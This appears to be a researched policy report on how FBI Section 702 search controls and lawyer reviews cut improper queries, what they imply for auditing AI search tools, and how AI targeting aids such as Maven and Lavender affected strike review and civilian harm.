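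The same summer, the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for batch jobs of 100 or more searches, and in September 2023 it extended the rule to all batch jobs. Reviewers had traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batch jobs from 2019 to 2021. Since September 2023 they have found two batch searches that failed the legal test. That number is low partly because staff nearly stopped using the feature, going from 51 batch jobs in spring 2022 to five in spring 2025.

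From March 2022, searches about politicians and journalists needed the personal approval of the FBI's deputy director. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the Inspector General that he had refused several requests, sometimes because the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. His account can't be checked because the FBI keeps no record of refused requests. The Inspector General asked it to start keeping one, but the bureau declined because only approved requests lead to searches. Without a record of refusals, though, outsiders can't tell whether the deputy director reviews requests carefully or approves them all.

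The FBI introduced penalties in June 2023. An employee whose negligence leads to an improper search loses access until they complete retraining. After a second case within two years, a lawyer must approve all of that employee's searches for at least two weeks. A third case leads to a full review, which can result in a misconduct referral. By November 2024 the FBI had decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. It had referred one employee for investigation of suspected deliberate or reckless misconduct. The Inspector General judged that the penalties had probably improved compliance but couldn't measure by how much.

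Congress added the last control. Since April 2024, FBI staff have needed approval from a lawyer or supervisor before any search about an American, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The FBI lets only lawyers give this approval. The same law required the Justice Department to audit every such search. In the first year, its lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches and found 127 that broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the legal test, 37 of them only because somebody mistyped a search term. Only 18 lacked enough facts to justify them.

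### Three million to seven thousand

| Year to November | FBI searches about Americans | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Opt-in default; approval of large batches; free-text reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Deputy director's approval for sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties; approval of all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyer's approval for every search about an American |
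| 2025 | 7,413 | None of comparable size |

Measuring from 2021 overstates the fall, because batch jobs for one investigation, into foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure, accounted for most of that year's increase. Between 2020 and 2022, the number fell by 86%, and by 2024 it had fallen by more than 99% from its 2020 level.

The FBI also changed how it counts searches. It used to count every search, which gave up to 3.4 million for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. Now it counts each search term once, however often staff use it. For example, six searches that use three email addresses count as three, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The table uses the new method for every year, so the change does not explain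 the decline. The figures also do not measure how many Americans the FBI looked up, since one person's name, phone number and two email addresses count as four.

Most of the fall in improper searches came from searching less. Between 2022 and the first year of universal approval, the share of searches found improper fell about fourfold, from 3.1% to 0.75%. The number of searches fell about 22-fold from 2022 to 2024. The periods and samples don't match exactly, but the difference between the two declines is too large for that to matter much.

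The falling volume also made universal approval practical. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes on each request and works 2,000 hours a year, the 9,089 searches of the first year would keep one lawyer busy. (This is higher than the table's 5,518 because it includes repeated searches and covers a different twelve months.) The 57,094 searches of 2023 would need about seven lawyers, and the nearly three million of 2021 about 370, unless they approved requests in batches. If Congress had imposed the rule in 2021, the lawyers would probably have delayed searches or approved them without real scrutiny. Changing the default first reduced this risk by removing searches that didn't need anyone's judgement.

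### The searches nobody counted

The counts for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete because the FBI's main search system did not record some searches about Americans. A filter let staff open a foreign target's messages, pick a name from a list of people who had been in contact with the target, and read only that person's messages. If the person was American, this amounted to a search about an American, but the system handled it as a way of sorting results and did not require a reason or a lawyer's approval.

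The Justice Department's lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024, and the FBI switched it off early in 2025 at their direction. It later returned, with its use prompting and recording the same information as an ordinary search. The lawyers cannot access the search system themselves and normally review its logs. The logs did not record the filter's use, so the lawyers could not have discovered it there. They have occasionally found such problems by visiting field offices and watching FBI staff use the system.

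Just Security argues that the true number of searches in both years is therefore unknown, and so is the share that broke the rules. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, gives a more forgiving account, drawing on a report by the government's privacy oversight board. In this account, agents were narrowing results they already had, which nobody had originally thought of as a separate search. The Justice Department's lawyers judged that "most, but not necessarily all" uses would have passed the legal test if the original search did.

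The filter may well have done little harm, but Just Security is right about the numbers. Whether the downward trend is also in doubt depends on how staff used the filter. If they used it at a steady rate, every year's total is too low but the decline is still real. If they used it more as ordinary searches became more burdensome, some of the decline is not real. No records exist to show which happened.

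It was not the only such tool. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the court approved the programme for another year on 17 March 2026, but that the judge raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the National Security Agency and elsewhere. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, cites press reports that the FBI had been using a second, similar filter. The ruling was still secret in early June, when Wyden (2026), a senator who has long pressed for reform, told colleagues that it described "serious abuses".

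### What the FBI may be missing

Several witnesses from the FBI and the Justice Department told the Inspector General they feared the decline meant that staff were avoiding searches they ought to run, and that the bureau could miss a threat as a result. The witnesses offered three explanations. Staff have to write a justification and fill in a long approval form. They then have to answer questions from two sets of auditors, sometimes about searches they ran months earlier, a burden witnesses called "audit fatigue". They also worry about punishment, which some call "FISA jail".

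There is little evidence that reluctance explains the fall in searches. Nobody has analysed the cause, and none of the interviewees who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, only that they had heard this from colleagues. Still, ODNI also lists "individual caution" among the reasons the numbers remain low, and people may not want to tell an inspector that they have stopped doing part of their job. Since June 2023, one medium-sized field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for all Section 702 searches, including those about foreigners. Its staff told the Inspector General that they liked the "top cover" this gave them.

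The FBI's figures suggest that the avoided searches would have added little. In 2024, 38% of searches about Americans returned any Section 702 data, compared with only 28% in 2025, according to a letter reported in The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans' data last year* (2026). The FBI ran roughly 1,900 more searches in 2025, but about 2,100 returned data in each year. This resembles New York's street stops, where the stops that officers gave up had mostly found nothing.

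But an empty result can be useful. ODNI gives the example of a search that clears a traveller who shares a name with a terrorist. A single missed search could also matter more than thousands of empty ones. Because logs record only the searches people ran, overseers who rely on them will tend to notice improper searches and overlook missed ones.

The delays are easier to document. Requests that needed the deputy director's approval sometimes waited for weeks or months, though several witnesses thought slow deliberation was right for searches about politicians and journalists. Witnesses generally found that ordinary searches were approved quickly. Almost all of them wanted a practice system where new staff could learn to write searches without risking a violation, but the FBI's main search system is too old to support one.

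### Who audits after the reforms

The audit office has never had a full staff. During the Inspector General's review, its national security unit had three employees and three contractors, and more than a dozen posts were empty. It had put forward candidates by January 2025, when the Trump administration froze civilian hiring. In March the FBI told the office it would become part of another division and lose its senior post. Its head resigned in April. The contract that supplied half of the unit's remaining staff was due to end in 2026.

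The department's lawyers, who don't work for the FBI, mattered more. Their duty to review every search about an American was due to end on 20 April 2026 under the 2024 law. The Inspector General recommended that they continue the reviews after that date and that the audit office stop duplicating their work, which might also relieve some of the audit fatigue. The FBI replied that it would keep working with the lawyers to review all such searches.

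Congress then let Section 702 lapse. The administration wanted an 18-month extension without changes. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension, which needed a two-thirds majority, by 218 votes to 198, DeCamp (2026) reported in *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*. Thomas Massie, one of 19 Republicans who voted against it, demanded a warrant for searches about Americans. The law had already lost much of its Democratic support because President Trump chose a loyalist, Bill Pulte, to lead the intelligence agencies, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

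The law expired the next day, but the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027 under the court's existing approval. The court approves the FBI's search rules each year as part of the same process, so they should last until then too. In November the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before the new Congress takes over. Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

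Both sides of the debate over a warrant requirement cite the success of the FBI's controls. Opponents can point to the small number of searches and the high compliance rate. The government used to object that warrants would overwhelm the courts, and Just Security replies that the small number of searches makes them practical. It adds that a warrant requirement would ease agents' fears, because an agent with a weak case would only have an application turned down. Both arguments rely on counts that leave out use of the filter.

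### Which controls would work for AI tools

Excluding the most sensitive records by default is the easiest control to copy for an organisation that gives its staff an AI search tool. Users can still ask for those records, and people who don't want them are barely affected.

Batch approval is harder to copy when an AI agent does the searching. A person can give the agent a single instruction, and it may run hundreds of searches to carry it out. These searches share one reason, as in a batch job, but a lawyer has no list to approve because the agent chooses each search after reading the results of the last. An organisation could instead limit which records the agent may open and how many searches it may run before a person has to agree to more.

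A log of conversations with an AI assistant can have the same gap that the filter left in the FBI's log. People do much of their searching with an assistant through follow-up questions such as "and which of these people did she write to?", and a log that records only the first question misses these. A log that records every step may be too long for a person to read, so its owner has to decide early on what counts as a use.

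Requiring approval before every search works for investigations that last for weeks, but not for an officer who wants to identify a stranger in the street. An emergency exception broad enough for that officer would soon cover most scans. The FBI's legal test concerns only whether someone had a good reason to search. None of the controls checks whether the user understood the result, even though a face match or an AI-written summary is most likely to mislead at that point.

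The FBI also had advantages that most organisations lack. It ran the systems itself, so it could change the default for every user in one summer. Its reviewers worked for somebody else and had to report violations to a court, which could refuse to approve the rules. Even so, the default changed only about five years after the first reports of rising violations. A police department that buys a search tool from a vendor usually has no outside reviewer, and the vendor decides what the log records.

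## How did AI targeting aids move down the chain of command?

The FBI began requiring a second person's approval in its search tool after thousands of staff were already using it. Armies normally require that approval from the start, because the analyst who spots a possible target does not decide whether to attack it. AI has made the analyst's part much faster, and the American military now gives accounts on its main targeting aid to people far below the headquarters that used to do this work. An account doesn't give its holder the authority to strike, but it affects how much work reaches the people who have it.

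### From finding to firing

The targeting aid is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version and the steps soldiers take to strike a target.

| Step | Who does it | What Maven does |
|---|---|---|
| Find a possible target | Intelligence analysts | Highlights objects in images for the analyst to review |
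| Identify and locate it | Intelligence analysts | Combines satellite, drone and other data on one map |
| Check that it is a lawful target and rank it | Commanders and their staff | Puts the information in one place |
| Approve the strike | The chain of command | Carries the request and the answer |
| Assign a unit and a weapon | Staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes | Replaces a manual process |
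| Fire | The firing unit | Passes on the target |
| Assess the damage | Intelligence analysts | Stores the assessments |

Most of the time saved seems to come from sorting images and passing requests between offices faster. Someone still has to decide whether a building is a barracks or a block of flats, and that decision takes up a larger share of the process as the other steps speed up.

### From an image project to 100,000 accounts

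In April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up a small team, code-named Project Maven, to bring machine learning into military intelligence because analysts had more images than they could look at. Hiring another 1,000 analysts was not feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), which covered a speech by the team's director.

The Army first gave the project to a military intelligence brigade. But Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the team, wanted to bring intelligence and operations closer together and found willing partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, which the Army sends to crises at short notice. The corps started using the Maven Smart System in late 2020, in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System*. The tool therefore moved from people who study images to people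 who plan artillery fire before it moved down the chain of command. Before Maven, the Army staff who coordinate strikes had no easy access to satellite images.

Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, widely considered the most efficient in the country's military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000. The comparison probably overstates the software's effect, because the corps built and tested its system in exercises, where units fire at practice targets, while the Iraq cell worked in a war. The 20 people also don't include the engineers from at least 21 companies who helped develop the system. Even if the true reduction in staff was much smaller, a corps could now do work that had needed a very large headquarters.

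The biggest growth came in 2026. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, took place in between. The official said "Everybody wants this" and that the Pentagon was extending Maven to all the commands and the National Guard. In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a permanent programme by the end of the fiscal year. By September, it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

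The Marine Corps went furthest in opening access. Its first licence, in August 2025, covered only certain commands on one secret network, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). A new licence took effect on 1 October 2026. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the instruction, which lets "all assigned and attached personnel at any echelon" of the commands it covers get accounts, including the reserves. They can use Maven on any network they are already cleared for. The Corps opened this access before updating its implementation plan, which it promised to do later.

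Maven's user numbers exaggerate how many people work on targets. The system also holds troop records and supply data, and Marines now use it to file routine situation reports, so a supply clerk may count as a user. About 5,500 Marines, a small part of the service, used it in the month before an August 2026 training summit. Access is also more limited near the front. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Army units said they were still struggling with ill-fitting versions of the map software soldiers use on their phones.

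### An account is not permission to fire

Commanders delegate the authority to strike through orders and rules of engagement, which a software licence doesn't change. In the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven sent each request up the chain of command for approval. It can also limit what users see by role and security clearance. A defence official told the news site NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

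The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on how much of the decision a machine may take over. It requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

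The phrase is deliberately loose. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that under the directive a human has always been "in the loop", meaning that a person selects the targets. The directive does not go that far, since it neither bans weapons that choose their own targets nor requires manual control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

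The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapon systems. A new missile that picks its own targets would normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before it enters service. Software that ranks 500 buildings for a person to approve apparently needs neither approval, although it may have more influence on what gets hit. The person who approves the strike is still bound by the law of war, but the directive leaves a gap in how thoroughly anyone must test the software that produced the list.

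On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The January 2023 version was therefore in force during the Iran campaign. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gives the purpose as adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which is broad enough to include targeting aids.

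CSIS argues that the update will matter only if it extends the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Even then, Maven would fall outside the definition as long as a person approved each strike. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, also in June, would instead require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a register of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS reports that the draft would also require appropriate human judgement when the military uses AI to plan attacks, without explaining what that involves.

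An approval can meet any of these standards and still be a formality. Witnesses at a September hearing in Washington warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether it is enough depends partly on how much time each approval gets.

### Half an hour for each target

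Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Epic Fury. That is about 342 targets a day. Assuming one person spent half an hour checking each target, enough time to look at recent images and ask a colleague a question, the checks would take 171 hours of work a day.

| Period | Strikes a day | Hours of review a day | Reviewers on 12-hour shifts |
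|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 500 | 42 |
| First 96 hours | 500 | 250 | 21 |
| All 38 days | 342 | 171 | 14 |

The first row uses NOTUS's figure for attacks that the AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate, and the second uses Terrill's figure of more than 2,000 targets.

The American military can easily find 14 reviewers, or even 42, so the pace of the campaign doesn't prove that anyone rushed. But the table's figures are based on one check by one person and include only targets that were struck. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each spent half an hour per target, matching the 38-day average pace would take about 43 people. If reviewers also rejected one candidate for every target they approved, it would take about 86.

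The small cell that makes Maven attractive would struggle with this load. Twenty people who did nothing else for 12 hours would have had about 14 minutes for each of the first day's 1,000 attacks. Army leaders told Probasco's team they were aiming for 1,000 decisions an hour across the firing units. At half an hour per decision, that would require 500 reviewers working at once. If the 20-person cell made all the decisions, it would have 72 seconds for each. Many would be quick, since the goal includes dismissing objects that are obviously not targets, but the approvals would have to fit into the same hour.

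Planners can do much of the checking before a war starts, because targets such as bridges and air bases don't move. This spreads the work over months, but the information can go out of date. American forces mistakenly hit an Iranian girls' school that reportedly outdated data had labelled as a military site. A target approved before the war may need rechecking on the day of the strike, when reviewers are busiest.

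Wider access could add to the queue of proposals awaiting review. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of Maven's 100,000 users each proposed one target a day. At half an hour per proposal, reviewers would face 500 hours of work each day. The commander could assign more reviewers or let junior officers approve some strikes. Spending less time on each proposal would be easier than either, and it needs no order or change of policy. Police officers can run searches on their phones without anyone's approval, whereas the military still requires approval before a strike, even as the tool spreads. But that review may get weaker as proposals pile up.

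### A network that could not see its users

The Army is also building a battlefield network called Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. It connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and troops use tablets to reach planning tools and data wherever they are, according to The Defense Post. In July 2025, the Army awarded a prototype contract worth nearly $100 million to a team led by the defence company Anduril that includes Palantir and Microsoft.

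On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo describing the prototype as "very high risk". The Army could not "control who sees what", see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025). Chiulli warned that an enemy could gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

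Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and the team had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army said it had mitigated the risks, as Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. None of these replies contradicts the memo's account of the prototype in early September. Palantir's reply covers only its platform, while the memo also concerned applications that other companies had added.

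Prototypes are meant to reveal such problems, and the review caught these before the Army extended the network to the whole force. But the developers had the network sharing data with soldiers before it could record what soldiers did with the data. Flock's plate-reader network and the FBI's database kept logs that people could read years later. If a network without such logs contributed to a bad strike, an investigator might be unable to establish who had seen the warning signs.

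In June 2026, the Army chose Anduril's Lattice software to carry the network's data as it expands, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Army had awarded Anduril a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion that March. The fixes will matter more when a whole army uses the network than they did for a prototype, and the evidence for them so far is mostly statements by the Army and its suppliers.

### Ukraine's Delta

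Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, spread up the chain of command instead. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. Developers later added tools that units asked for, such as secure messaging, friend-or-foe identification and live drone video with AI analysis. Delta combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and allied intelligence with reports that civilians send through a chatbot.

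Ukrainian drone units also make strike decisions close to the front. A typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Drones now fly roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war.

CSIS contrasts this with the American habit of starting from a grand plan at headquarters and pushing it down to users. But Delta is partly centralised. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, told senators that it links every drone, sensor and shooting platform in a single network, whereas the American services each build their own. A shared network helps a platoon see what its neighbours see, but it could also help a general watch the platoon. Bloom and colleagues' study of manufacturing firms found that better communications tended to move decisions up to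 managers. CSIS says Delta's designers put soldiers' needs ahead of a commander's ability to micromanage, but later commanders could use the same data to do so.

Drone teams have one advantage over a distant targeting cell because each team has its own commander. The number of people who approve strikes therefore grows with the number of teams, and nobody has to work through 342 requests a day. The commander may also know the area, but is part of the crew, works under the same pressure and depends on the same video. A more distant headquarters may have a lawyer on hand, or another source that contradicts the pilot.

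The comparison with Iran is limited because much of the American campaign consisted of long-range strikes that no front-line crew could have approved. Ukraine may not keep its arrangement. CSIS treats the need for three to six people per drone as a problem for software to solve, and expects software to choose and attack targets without an operator before long. The engineer and the pilot are mostly labour that an army would like to save, but the commander is also the only crew member whose job is to refuse strikes.

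## Did more civilians come to harm as strike decisions moved down?

American commanders began letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes before AI targeting aids spread. In the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, senior officers at first approved most air strikes. Late in 2016 the coalition's commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, let officers closer to the fighting approve them. Civilian deaths rose over the following year, but bombing also increased and the fighting moved into crowded cities.

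The same difficulty affects every later case that involves AI. Deaths can rise for several reasons. A force may hit more targets, which raises the toll without raising deaths per strike. Its rules may loosen, which should have an effect from the date of the order, with or without software. Each target may get less review, which lets through mistakes that reviewers would have caught with another half hour. Or software may pick the wrong place or person, which leaves a wrong output in the log if one was kept.

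### A sergeant's authority

Talon Anvil was a secret American cell that picked targets in Syria around the clock between 2014 and 2019. Dave Philipps, one of the New York Times reporters who revealed the unit in December 2021, told the radio station WVAS that it had only about 20 people, mostly soldiers from the Army's Delta Force. The highest-ranking enlisted Delta operator on duty, often a sergeant, had the authority to order a strike, according to The Week's summary of the Times investigation.

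The cell still had to follow rules to protect civilians, which could mean watching a building by drone for hours. The Times reported that the cell's members skipped most of these checks by calling strikes self-defence. They were choosing the label that determined how closely their own strikes were reviewed, much like the police officers who typed "inv" to explain a number-plate search.

Talon Anvil killed civilians at ten times the rate of similar operations elsewhere, according to AlterNet's *'Stomach-wrenching' report exposes secret US strike command's high civilian death toll* (2021). Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who had tracked such operations in Afghanistan, made the comparison. It is imperfect because Talon Anvil supported a fast offensive through Syrian towns. But the cell also alarmed its partners in the military and the CIA, who were fighting in the same places.

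The Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells*, a reply from West Point, objects that the Times told the story like a film trailer and made the soldiers seem inhuman. Talon Anvil was one unit, and others may have used the same authority more carefully. Software probably had little to do with Talon Anvil's record, since Maven did not reach Iraq and Syria until December 2017, although some later strikes may have used it.

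Death totals for the whole campaign can't show whether moving strike decisions down led to more civilian harm. The coalition accepts that it killed 1,417 civilians, while Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths, estimates at least 8,300. The offensive on the large city of Mosul had begun about two months before Townsend's order. The assaults on west Mosul and the city of Raqqa came in the months after the order, and they would have killed many people under the old rules too.

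### Somalia before and after Maven

American special forces in Somalia began using Maven's image recognition at an airbase in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars and the news site The Intercept, compares the two years before with the two years after. It uses Airwars' records of strikes that local people or officials attributed to American forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the numbers.

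| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from there being more strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The extra strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 are due to whatever made the average strike deadlier.

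Those 19 may be due to chance. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap as wide as the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would still appear about one time in four. Death tolls vary even more, because a few strikes can cause most of the deaths. The Pentagon accepts that its operations killed 153 civilians worldwide in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) shows that more than nine in ten of them died in two attacks in Yemen.

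The rules had also changed. On 30 March 2017, The New York Times reported that President Trump had declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. In practice, they had to gather supporting evidence from informants, drone video and intercepted calls, according to The War Horse's interview with Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led American special operations in Africa. Bolduc told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". Officers lower down the chain of command could now also approve strikes.

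This change came eight months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes 16 months of strict rules with eight months of loose ones. Splitting the records at March 2017 as well as at December would show whether strikes increased before the software arrived, which Maven could not have caused.

Software error is harder to assess. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi draws on, reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. Those figures are not specific to Somalia, and the developers had used drone footage from there to train the models. A low score can also reflect either missed objects or misidentified ones. Overlooking a truck does not itself endanger civilians, but mistaking a farmer's truck for a gun carrier might.

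Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm, and concedes that other factors contributed. The Intercept titled the article *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which is correct about the order of events, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding about cause.

Even the death count varies by source. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007, using only reports that it grades as fair or that the military has confirmed. Shabibi's two periods alone add up to 104, so he must have used a looser standard. The military has confirmed five deaths. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that the military has also stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in Somalia, so anyone who repeats the comparison for 2026 will have to rely on local reports.

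### "No way of knowing"

Two other American strikes show why researchers can rarely tell how much the software contributed. In October 2019, special forces raided the Syrian compound of Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two farm labourers on their way home, and a third, who gave his name as Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

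Maven's part in that strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. By her account, the software correctly identified a vehicle. If Barakat is telling the truth, a person made the mistake of treating an unexplained car near a raid as a threat, though nobody would have had to judge that car without the software.

In February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, said Maven had helped find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. The military accepted responsibility and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars asked about the software for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first replied that there was no sign of AI in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing"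 whether this strike was among those the official had described.

Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. The agency that runs Maven's image recognition already puts a standard label on intelligence products that AI has generated. If that label stayed in the file for each strike, investigators could at least separate the strikes that used AI from those that didn't. The label wouldn't be enough to learn why the software suggested a target. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned at the September hearing in Washington that this can be difficult to reconstruct when systems are complex, Oliverio reports.

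### Gaza

The Israeli military has used at least two AI-assisted targeting systems in Gaza. The Gospel proposes targets such as buildings, and Lavender scores people by their apparent links to Hamas. Most public information about Lavender comes from an April 2024 report by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

They said Lavender had at one stage marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the report, officers used that time mainly to check that the target was a man, and the army had adopted the list after a sample suggested it was about 90% accurate.

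At 20 seconds each, one person could approve the entire list in about 206 hours. If the 90% accuracy rate held across the list, around 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking each target's sex would remove almost none of them. It is hard to separate software error from thin review here, because the software produced the wrong names and the review was too short to find them.

The rules also allowed civilian deaths that did not result from software errors or missed checks. The officers told Abraham that they could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued within hours of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each risked up to 20 civilian lives. An officer could correctly identify a militant and approve a strike expecting it to kill a family nearby,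 if the number of deaths was within the limit.

The software still mattered, because permission to bomb junior militants is of little use to an army that can't identify them. A list of 37,000 names made the looser rule usable on a large scale. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* quotes Abraham's view that AI gave Israel the results of carpet bombing along with the legitimacy of a data-based assault.

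The Israeli military denies much of this. It told +972 that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. On the 2023 order, it acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after the attack but said they remained lawful. It also argues that its systems make strikes more precise. The officers spoke anonymously and may have seen only part of the process, but no outsider has examined the logs that could show which side is right.

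The accounts show that more targets, looser rules and less review came within weeks of each other, but they give no basis for estimating how many of the deaths resulted from each change.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead. A United Nations mission later reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

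The mistake behind the strike was about ten years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which it had once been. Between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced it off from the base, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt, according to Just Security. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officers at Central Command reportedly prepared the strike from the agency's outdated entry without comparing it with recent images.

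People had several chances to correct the entry. In 2019 an analyst recorded the changes in an intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times. Reviewers later looked at the building more than once without updating the entry. The targeting platform also displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that staff ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

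Reports differ on AI's role, but they are compatible. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame people, and points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. If a database wrongly lists a site as a naval base, a program that relies on it can recommend the site without making a mistake of its own, and the recommendation will look like a new finding. A human reviewer who consults the same database doesn't provide an independent check.

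The ignored warnings are the best evidence in any of these cases that there was too little review. But haste can't be the only cause, because the entry was also wrong during years when nobody was in a hurry. The number of targets probably contributed too, because a campaign that needs thousands of targets at once will reach the entries that analysts have neglected longest. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026), and then it became one of the war's main targets.

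The Minab strike is weak evidence that delegation was at fault. The agency that kept the entry and the officers who prepared the strike were part of large central organisations with specialists and the latest satellite images. It is not publicly known who gave the final approval. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion and he had not led the inquiry.

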